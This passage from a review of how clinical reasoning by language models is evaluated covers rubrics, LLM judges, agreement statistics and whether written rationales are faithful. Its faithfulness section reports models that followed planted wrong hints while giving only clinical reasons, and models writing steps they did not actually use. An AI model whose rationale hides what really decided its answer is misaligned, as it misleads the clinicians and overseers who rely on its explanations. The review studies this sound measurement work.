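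The choice of panel also affects the scores. In *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 985 students had a median score of 69.1 when 20 residents formed the panel and 65.4 when 20 experienced physicians did. That difference is about as large as the one between o3 and GPT-4o. *Criterion scores, construct validity and reliability of a web-based instrument* reports a more basic objection from Lineberry and colleagues, that giving credit for every answer a panel member chose can make the scoring key logically inconsistent. If the panel splits, one student could earn credit for saying a finding supports a diagnosis and another for saying it counts against it.

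### Checking a rationale step by step

Researchers have since built instruments specifically for the text that language models write. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, made a benchmark called MedR-Bench from 1,453 published case reports. The reference reasoning for each case comes from the discussion section of the report. An automated system, itself based on a language model, splits the tested model's rationale into steps, checks them against medical sources online and calculates three scores:

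- Efficiency = steps that add something new ÷ all steps in the rationale
- Factuality = factually correct steps ÷ steps that add something new
- Completeness = reference steps that appear in the rationale ÷ all reference steps

Suppose a rationale has ten steps. Two repeat earlier steps, and one of the remaining eight is false. Its efficiency is 8/10 (80%) and its factuality is 7/8 (87.5%). If the case report gives six steps and the rationale covers three of them, its completeness is 3/6 (50%).

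Qiu and colleagues tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. About 90% or more of the models' steps were factually correct, but the models often left out critical steps. Case reports are an imperfect standard for completeness, because their authors already know the diagnosis when they write the discussion and may leave out steps that seemed obvious. The team could not calculate completeness for the part of the benchmark on ordering tests, because the reports rarely explained why doctors had ordered particular ones.

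*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from existing medical datasets. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps needed to answer each question, and a third settled any disagreement. A model's score on a question is the share of these reference steps that its rationale supports. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, checks for the steps one at a time.

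### Why completeness and correctness need separate scores

The MedThink-Bench score measures only completeness. A rationale that contained every expert step along with a false claim about a drug would score 100%. This kind of scoring also favours long answers, since each extra sentence may match another expert step and can't lower the score.

In a widely quoted result from Brodeur and colleagues, a language model scored 89% on questions about managing patients, compared with 34% for physicians. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the graders added up points across 22 items and took none away for wrong or unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything can therefore earn most of the points and outscore a doctor who names only the tests the patient needs. The model's plans may still have been better than the physicians',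 but this kind of score cannot show whether they were.

Ruan and colleagues, as cited by Jiang and colleagues, found a similar pattern outside the clinic, in a study of long expert texts in nine fields, including medicine. On average, models covered more than two-thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on F1, which is low if either completeness or correctness is low. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

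Scoring correctness alone would reward leaving things out. "A pulmonary embolism is possible" is true of the woman with the hip replacement, so a model that wrote only that would make no errors. Averaging the correctness and completeness scores doesn't help much. A rationale that is complete but half wrong gets the same average as one that is correct but half complete, although a doctor has to find the false statements in the first and notice what is missing from the second.

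### Weighting the criteria by importance

Some omissions matter much more than others, so several rubrics weight each criterion. One is HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025). *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that 262 physicians helped to build it and that it covers 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria. Criteria for harmful content carry negative weights, so graders can also subtract points. HealthBench covers accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities of an answer. Jiang and colleagues consider it a good way to judge answers but not a full rubric for clinical reasoning.

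Ismail and colleagues built a much smaller test with more emphasis on reasoning. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and an ideal answer to each. One case was an overnight digoxin poisoning in a patient with heart failure. The team split the answers into 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A model's score is the weight of the criteria it meets as a share of the total weight. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.47, GPT 5.4 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37.

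| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The three models met 32.4% to 41.7% of the 108 critical criteria, and all three missed the same 55. In the heart failure case, for example, they all kept the admission diagnosis and ignored a blood marker that had fallen from 1,240 to 680, a sign that the patient was no longer overloaded with fluid.

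The models did about as well on critical criteria as on those with weights of 3 and 4. Their better performance on less important criteria depends on the ten trivial ones, many of which were probably about format, since the models met all the criteria for style and seven of the eight for following instructions. Ismail and colleagues describe the pattern as an inversion of clinical priority, in which models do best on what matters least, but the table supports the narrower conclusion that the models were good at presentation and poor at the medicine, regardless of its importance.

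The scores are low partly because the team kept a case only if the three models averaged below 0.60 on it. In total, 55 critical criteria (51%) were met by no model, and 33 of those came from one case, about a woman pregnant with twins who had pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and asthma. Without that case, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls to 31%.

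Missing a critical criterion wasn't always dangerous. In the pre-eclampsia case, the clinicians wanted the models to weigh the benefits of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, against its risk to a patient with asthma. The models ruled the drug out. That is poor reasoning, because she might need it, but it errs towards caution about her asthma.

### Capping the score after a critical omission

A weighted rubric can still give a high score to an answer with one dangerous omission. Suppose the woman with the suspected embolism had a bleeding stomach ulcer last week, and the model recommends a full dose of a blood thinner without mentioning the ulcer. The rubric for her case has 40 points, 5 of them for recognising the ulcer. If the model meets every other criterion, it scores 35/40, or 88%, for advice that could kill her. A heavier weight on the ulcer would lower the score, but points for clear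 writing and a well-ordered list of diagnoses could still offset the loss.

Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the score of any response with a safety-critical omission, however good the rest is. With a cap of 30%, the advice about the blood thinner would get 30%.

A cap works only if it applies to few criteria. In each of Ismail and colleagues' five cases, there were at least two critical criteria that no model met. If missing any critical criterion triggered the cap, all 15 responses would be capped, and testers could no longer tell the better ones from the worse. *GAPS* (2025), another clinical benchmark, sorts bad content into four levels, in increasing order of severity: irrelevant statements, errors that leave the final recommendation safe, inferior but plausible treatments, and dangerous recommendations such as an overdose. A tester could apply the cap only to the most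 serious level.

Capping also increases the effect of individual grading mistakes. If a grader overlooks a mention of the ulcer, the model loses 5 points out of 40 under a simple sum, but its score drops from 100% to 30% under the cap.

### How well human graders agree

Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes rather than between graders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. For IDEA, Jiang and colleagues report moderate values of 0.53 for how students presented the case, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. IDEA's developers recommended it only for feedback and lower-stakes grading.

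For R-IDEA, Schaye and colleagues found agreement of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90), which suggests that describing exactly what earns each point helps graders agree. But only three graders scored the 50 notes, whereas the IDEA study used 22 trained raters. All three were on the panel that wrote R-IDEA and had already discussed their disagreements over 90 other notes, so graders new to R-IDEA may well agree less. The team had also used the original IDEA on 15 notes and reached only 0.55, but with so few notes the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.84.

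Agreement can be lower still when doctors grade language models. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, a set of medical tasks for language models, in which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.43 with each other. A panel of LLM judges reached 0.47 with the clinicians. Because the clinicians agreed so little with each other, their ratings were an unreliable standard, and the panel's slightly higher figure is not good evidence that it graded better than they did.

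### Agreement beyond chance

For yes-or-no criteria, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two graders gave the same verdict. It can be high even when a grader is poor at spotting bad work. If nearly all rationales are good, two graders who pass almost everything will usually agree, even without reading the text.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says yes. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

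Suppose a doctor and an LLM judge each decide whether each rationale in two sets of 100 is safe. One set is mostly safe, and the other is evenly split between safe and unsafe rationales.

| | Mostly safe set | Evenly mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 85 | 45 |
| Both say unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| Only the doctor says safe | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge says safe | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
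| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the mostly safe set, each grader says "safe" 90 times. By chance, both would say "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the rationales and "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the evenly mixed set, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

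Some researchers distrust kappa because of this sensitivity. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for test sets in which most correct labels are the same, because it can drop sharply even when graders nearly always agree. The paper instead reports other statistics, including PABAK, which for a yes-or-no decision is twice the raw agreement minus one. PABAK is 0.80 for both sets in the table.

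The drop in kappa is useful for safety testing. The doctor found ten unsafe rationales in the first set, and the judge caught only five of them. In the second set, the judge caught 45 out of 50. PABAK is the same for both sets, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The clearest report would pair any summary statistic with the share of unsafe rationales that the judge caught.

### Language models as graders

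Researchers use LLM judges mainly because human grading is slow. Grading the models' rationales on MedThink-Bench took Zhou and colleagues' experts about 62 hours and an LLM judge about five.

When the judge had the experts' list of steps, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model wrote the rationales. When it had to identify the required steps itself, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also scored the models far too high, giving all twelve between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

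The higher correlations are good evidence that a language model can find listed steps in a text, but weaker evidence that it can judge medical reasoning, because the human graders were also checking for the annotated steps. Correlation also doesn't reveal a constant bias. A judge that scored every rationale 0.2 higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. Some judges did inflate scores. Three small Llama models scored one set of rationales between 0.70 and 0.89, while larger models scored the same set between 0.52 and 0.55.

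Ismail and colleagues also found that LLM judges could apply a detailed checklist. Three judges agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. The paper doesn't report kappa, but the clinicians marked 38% of the criteria as met. If the judges did so about equally often, chance agreement would be about 53% and kappa between 0.85 and 0.89. That is impressive, but the judges were the same three models that had written the answers. Also, when at least two judges disagreed with a clinician, the team asked the clinician to look again. If the agreement figures date from after that step, the judges had some influence on the decisions they were compared against.

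The largest audit of LLM judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested 21 judges on three general benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two answers to the same question, every judge's raw agreement with humans was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 84.9%.

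Jiang and colleagues cite this gap of 33 to 41 points as a general finding, but it applies only to MT-Bench. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench, and none of the three benchmarks is medical. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one-third, which would turn a raw agreement of 84.9% into a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but these results don't justify subtracting 33 to 41 points from the agreement figures in a clinical study.

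The audit's other results don't depend on this calculation. Judges that did well on one benchmark could do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench. Consistent judges could still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when asked again, but it strongly favoured answers in a particular position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges had less of this position bias, though one of the better ones still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Taking a majority vote did not reliably help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

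An answer's position matters less when a judge checks one rationale against a list, because there is no second answer to compare, but its length could matter more. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the judges' verdicts, whereas *When the Judge Changes* found that adding meaningless padding somewhat swayed even the stronger judges. The two studies measured different things, and neither tested long clinical rationales.

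If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the scores it produces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses but also 30% of incorrect ones. Suppose a model meets 40% of the critical criteria in a rubric. The judge will mark 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54% as met. To recover the true figure, testers subtract the false-acceptance rate from the judge's figure and divide by the difference between the two acceptance rates, which gives (54% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 40%. They need a sample of responses that doctors have also graded to estimate these rates, so errors in the doctors' grades make the correction less accurate.

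### What no instrument covers yet

Jiang and colleagues at King's College London compared instruments from medical education with those for language models and looked for gaps. One reviewer chose the sources and did not keep a full record of the searches, so the review could have missed an instrument.

A later entry in a hospital record sometimes adds to an earlier one and sometimes replaces it, and none of the instruments in the review addresses this difference. If a scan in March suggests cancer and a biopsy in April rules it out, a model that lists both in the right order may still wrongly treat cancer as possible. The TIMER-Eval benchmark tests whether models get the order of events and the trends right, but not whether they recognise that a later result has overturned an earlier one.

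Rubrics also only partly cover how uncertainty is expressed. Du and colleagues, whom the review cites, examined 1,200 clinical documents and found that models kept the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. The models turned "possible" findings into definite ones and definite findings into vague ones. No rubric yet covers uncertainty that should change as new results arrive, and the review found none that tests how a long written answer responds to a changed fact. *MamaBench* tests this only with short paired cases.

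Jiang and colleagues have proposed a rubric that combines these pieces. Graders give a response 1 to 5 points in each of seven areas: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. A separate flag marks any safety-critical error, so that high scores elsewhere can't hide it. Clinicians still have to decide for each case which findings and omissions matter.

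The five-point scales may make agreement harder. The team's review cites a study in which splitting broad judgements into yes-or-no questions raised raw agreement among LLM judges by 0.45. The review recommends converting rubrics into such questions for automated grading, but the team has not yet done so. It also hasn't tested whether graders using the rubric agree. It wants the first test to use fixed wording and responses that nobody has scored before, to avoid the advantage R-IDEA's graders had from practising together while still revising the form.

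## Does a model's written rationale show how it reached its answer?

A grader with a rubric sees only the written rationale, which may be convincing but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasons the model never used. They also argue that people can't rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

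Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A few sentences about a very large calculation must leave things out, so for some patients the explanation will not match the calculation. A critic who looks long enough will find such a case, so Jacovi and Goldberg think a simple verdict of "unfaithful" is not very informative. They would rather know how faithful the explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. For example, a hospital would want to know if a model's rationales followed its answers closely for chest pain but only loosely for rashes.

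### What physicians and lay people can rate

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete medical study so far, covering ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one part, the researchers asked each model for concise answers to 30 questions that patients had posted on a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

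| Quality rated | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Clear steps to take | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

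The physicians saw clear differences among the three models in accuracy and completeness, but the lay people trusted all three about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate were harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37), and lay trust was almost unrelated to accuracy (0.03). But for Gemini, trust rose with accuracy (0.47). Each correlation is based on only 30 answers, and agreement within both groups of raters was moderate. The team had capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness score.

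Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that the physicians' scores measure plausibility, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as measures of faithfulness. The physicians knew more about medicine than the lay people and could recognise when it was bad, but they knew no more about how the models had produced their answers.

### Planting a cue in the question

Testers can plant a known cause for a model's answer and check whether the rationale mentions it. The biasing-cue test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who pushed language models towards particular answers by adding features to the questions. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the result, the models' explanations never mentioned those features.

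Afolabi and colleagues applied the idea to 100 questions from MedQA, the licensing exam benchmark. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
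| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer might know it. But if a model changes its answer because of a hint and then gives only clinical reasons for the new answer, its rationale misrepresents how it reached that answer. ChatGPT and Gemini did this in most cases. The team used a program to search for phrases that acknowledged the hint, such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler acknowledgements.

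Claude mentioned the wrong hint more often, but it was no less likely to follow the hint when it did so (41 of 51 cases) than when it didn't (39 of 49). When the hint was correct, none of Claude's rationales mentioned it. This omission is mostly harmless, because Claude had already answered 89 of the 100 questions correctly without a hint.

A second cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct option. The models chose B only 1 or 2% of the time. No rationale mentioned the pattern, but the pattern had hardly influenced the answers, so there was little to mention. The team suggests that newer models may resist this kind of cue, or that MedQA questions are too easy for it to matter.

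*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The argument has some merit, because a hint might lead a model to look for evidence for the suggested answer, and the rationale might then accurately report what it found. Such a rationale would be incomplete rather than invented. But a doctor reading it would not know that the answer would have been different without the hint, which is what matters for most clinical purposes.

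In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to chest X-rays. They altered the text or the image in questions for six models that read both, and scored the explanations for clinical fidelity, causal attribution and calibration of confidence. Changes to the text shifted the explanations more than changes to the image did. Answer accuracy was a poor guide to explanation quality, and a model that acknowledged a planted cue did not necessarily ground its explanation in the evidence. Some open-source models were as accurate as the commercial ones but scored only 1.4% on attribution, compared with a still low 25.0% for the commercial models.

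Four radiologists also scored explanations to check the automated scoring. Kendall's tau is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and 0.09 for confidence. Moll and colleagues report the confidence result with caution, and so low a value gives little reason to rely on the confidence scores.

### Removing the evidence that a rationale cites

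A planted hint shows what a model does when someone misleads it. For an ordinary question, testers can instead remove a finding that the rationale relies on. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then asked the question again with one quotation at a time replaced by "REDACTED". This removes the evidence behind a step, though both they and Jiang and colleagues describe it as removing reasoning steps.

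They used three measures, each averaged over questions:

- Causal density is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- The damage rate is the share of removals that turn a right answer wrong, among questions the model first got right.
- The rescue rate is the share of removals that turn a wrong answer right, among questions the model first got wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
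|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Removing a step from the rationale changed the answer only about one time in ten. Afolabi and colleagues also found that, for every model, removing steps corrected wrong answers more often than it made correct answers wrong. They take this as a likely sign that the rationales are unfaithful.

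That conclusion is wrong because the two rates have different denominators. ChatGPT's 31% rescue rate applies to the 8 questions it first got wrong, and its 5% damage rate applies to the 92 it got right. Per 100 questions, ChatGPT lost about 4.6 right answers and gained about 2.5 when a step was removed. Claude lost about 9.5 and gained 2, and Gemini lost 8 and gained 2.4. Removing the evidence made all three models less accurate, as one would hope.

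A rescue is also questionable evidence that a rationale is unfaithful. Suppose a model cites a misleading rash as its reason for a wrong diagnosis. If removing the rash changes the diagnosis, then the rash did influence the answer, which is consistent with the rationale.

The low causal density is harder to interpret. One question describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and microbes trapped in large vacuoles inside his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. A doctor might use all three findings and still give the same answer if any one were missing, because the other two rule out the remaining options. Each step in this doctor's rationale would be honest even though no single step was necessary. The redaction was also incomplete, since the next sentence of the case still mentioned "his bacterial infections".

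Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers often scored lower on causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. Redundancy would produce this result, although they call it a paradox. Several findings usually point to a correct diagnosis, while a wrong one often depends on a single misread clue.

### Removing a whole concept from the case

Redacting what a rationale cites can't reveal what it leaves out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested for both kinds of error by examining every concept in a case, whether or not the rationale mentioned it. Their method has four stages:

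1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs.
2. It rewrites the question once for each concept, so that a reader can no longer tell that concept's value.
3. The tested model answers each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the difference between the distributions of answers with and without it, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.
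4. The second model checks how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.

A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each concept affects the model's answer and how often the model's explanations mention it. The score is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts that mattered least. The team estimated these scores with a statistical model that pools information across questions, because a single question has few concepts.

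On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% credible intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so their ranking is uncertain.

The method is more informative for individual cases. In one, the question is how best to manage the long-term care of a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. The table gives Claude's results for three of the concepts.

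| Concept | Causal effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status had a larger effect on Claude's answer than any other concept in the case, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. A doctor who read them would expect the same advice for a patient who arrived confused, and could be wrong. Checking the evidence cited in the explanations would not reveal this omission.

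The overall scores are less reliable. Matton and colleagues rescale the effects within each question before comparing them, so a question where no concept has much effect counts as much as one where a single finding decides the answer. For the same patient, GPT-4o's effects for these three concepts were 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, and differences that small may be mostly noise. Rescaling could lower the scores of strong models in particular, because their answers change less when one fact is removed. The method also works less well when concepts are correlated, because the remaining concept hints at the one that was removed.

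McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, applied the same measure to 20 MedQA questions. Without example questions in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17, a large Llama model 0.22 and a small one 0.29, and all three intervals included zero. When they asked for the explanation after the answer, the small Llama's score rose to 0.42 and GPT-4.1-mini's fell to 0.06. These intervals also overlap heavily, and 20 questions are too few to show that the prompt made the difference, although they report that prompt wording strongly affects faithfulness.

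### Deleting the written steps

The tests described so far change the question. In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the question the same and edited the rationale. They removed one sentence at a time, gave the model the remaining text, and recorded whether its answer changed. The necessity rate is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also gave the model each sentence by itself. The sufficiency rate is the share of sentences that bring back the original answer on their own. In their view, genuine reasoning should have high necessity and low sufficiency, and the opposite pattern is "decorative".

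They tested 16 models on six kinds of task, though not every model on every task. These are their main results on MedQA, with a row added for random guessing among four options.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.2% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 78.9% | 89.0% |
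| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 22.1% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73.2% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Random choice | 75% | 25% | 25% |

By the paper's thresholds, the four accurate models write decorative rationales, while Gemini and Nemotron reason step by step. But Nemotron's numbers are almost exactly those of a model that guesses, whose answer changes whenever it is asked again, regardless of what has been deleted. Gemini's 41.6% is also suspicious, because the same model answered 89% of Afolabi and colleagues' MedQA questions correctly. High necessity is evidence of reasoning only if the model's answers are also stable and mostly correct.

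The low figures have a different problem, which is that the model was still given the question. GPT-5.4 could probably have answered most of these questions without a rationale, so when it gives the same answer after seeing one of its own sentences, the sentence may have contributed nothing. Another problem is that if the sentence naming the diagnosis is left in, the model can copy the answer from it, however much it relied on the deleted sentence the first time.

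Deleting one step can't distinguish a useless step from a redundant one. Basu and Chakraborty themselves found that writing out a chain of thought raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school maths problems by 94 percentage points, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Its answers depended on the rationale as a whole but rarely on any single step, a pattern they call scaffolding and treat as a third category between genuine and decorative reasoning.

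Their argument against redundancy reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so the necessity rate should be no higher than 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% on film reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But if 0.1% is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000 and could be much smaller. Even with two complete routes, no single deletion would change the answer.

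A better test would remove every sentence that depends on the same finding, or compare the full rationale with none. It could also insert a mistake, which the model can't repair as easily as a gap. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven leading models using deletions, arithmetic errors, reversed logic and swapped facts. The written reasoning failed to drive the answer in roughly a fifth of trials, a much less damning result than Basu and Chakraborty's. The studies used different tasks and definitions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the type of edit matters a great deal.

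Still, some written steps probably don't contribute to the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) looked inside models and found that they often write steps they do not carry out internally, including passages where a model appears to stop and correct itself. Basu and Chakraborty also found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, needed its steps on five of the six tasks, all except MedQA. Exam questions may rely so much on recalled facts that even a reasoning model has little use for the steps it writes.

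### What a changed answer proves

An edit can change a model's answer even if the original rationale was unfaithful. Afolabi and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers on different days, so some of their 10% may be due to chance. Asking the unedited questions a second time would show how much. The unusual "REDACTED" marker could also change the answer by itself, although Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this effect is small.

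Tests that edit the rationale raise a further doubt, because a model may go along with whatever text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) examined this in medical models that read images by changing one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, putting the text back and checking whether the answer followed the change. Some versions labelled the same altered finding as the model's own, and others as a note from a senior radiologist or a medical student. The result depended mainly on how and where the text was inserted, so a tester could make the same model look more or less faithful by moving the text.

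Even a clear test result can confirm only part of a rationale. If removing "silver hair" from the baby's case changes the diagnosis, then the silver hair mattered. But the model may have matched a familiar phrase to a familiar disease, even though its rationale describes a chain of inference from pigment to immune cells. The result also doesn't rule out an influence that the rationale never mentions, like the mental status in Claude's answer about the young woman.

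The tests with planted hints avoid most of these difficulties because the tester knows the cause in advance and the effect was very large. They are the strongest evidence that a medical rationale can hide what determined the answer. They don't show how often this happens when nobody is trying to mislead the model. The deletion studies use ordinary questions, but they can't yet give a reliable estimate either.

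### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

A rationale can be medically correct without being faithful, and a doctor can still use it as an argument. For the woman with a suspected clot in her lung after a hip replacement, the model's rationale cites her low oxygen level and swollen calf. The doctor can check both in a minute. If she has both, they justify a scan however the model reached its answer. The check would also reveal an error if her calf weren't swollen. The rationale may also mention a finding the doctor had overlooked or a diagnosis worth ruling out, and a student could learn from it.

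The doctor can't safely use the rationale to predict the model's answer for the next patient. If the words "hip replacement" had produced the answer, the model might miss a clot in someone with the same oxygen level and swollen calf who had not had surgery. The rationale would also mislead a developer checking whether the model relies on a shortcut, because it would point to the calf. To find out what the answer depended on, both have to change the case and ask the model again.

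Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging explanations by whether they help users. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works.

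## How often do right answers and sound reasoning come apart?

Several teams have scored a model's answers and its expressed reasoning on the same cases, but none reports all four combinations of right or wrong answer and sound or unsound reasoning. They also define sound reasoning differently.

### Right answers with a flaw in the rationale

The clearest count is from Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, 207 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, a quiz with five answer options per image. They prompted it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, rated each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

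GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they couldn't look anything up. But about 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the rationale. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the step-by-step reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

A model can misdescribe an image and still answer correctly if the text of the question contains enough clues, as the Microsoft stress tests showed with later models. Some of the flaws were also minor, as when GPT-4V described three CT images when there were only two. A more serious flaw was that it gave no good reason for ruling out a condition that affects the pupils in a similar way but has a very different cause.

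Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When a second physician graded the 34 internal medicine questions, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the knowledge and only 0.47 for the image descriptions, where the graders found most of the flaws.

The true rate could be higher than 35.5%. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws behind GPT-4V's correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.92). Jin and colleagues suggest that physicians who are better at answering the questions may also be better at spotting flaws, in which case the weaker physicians probably missed some. But each specialty had only one physician, so the differences may also reflect GPT-4V reasoning worse in some specialties than in others.

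GPT-4V is long out of date, so its rate is weak evidence about current models. The rate also can't be compared with a human one, because the team did not grade the physicians' own rationales.

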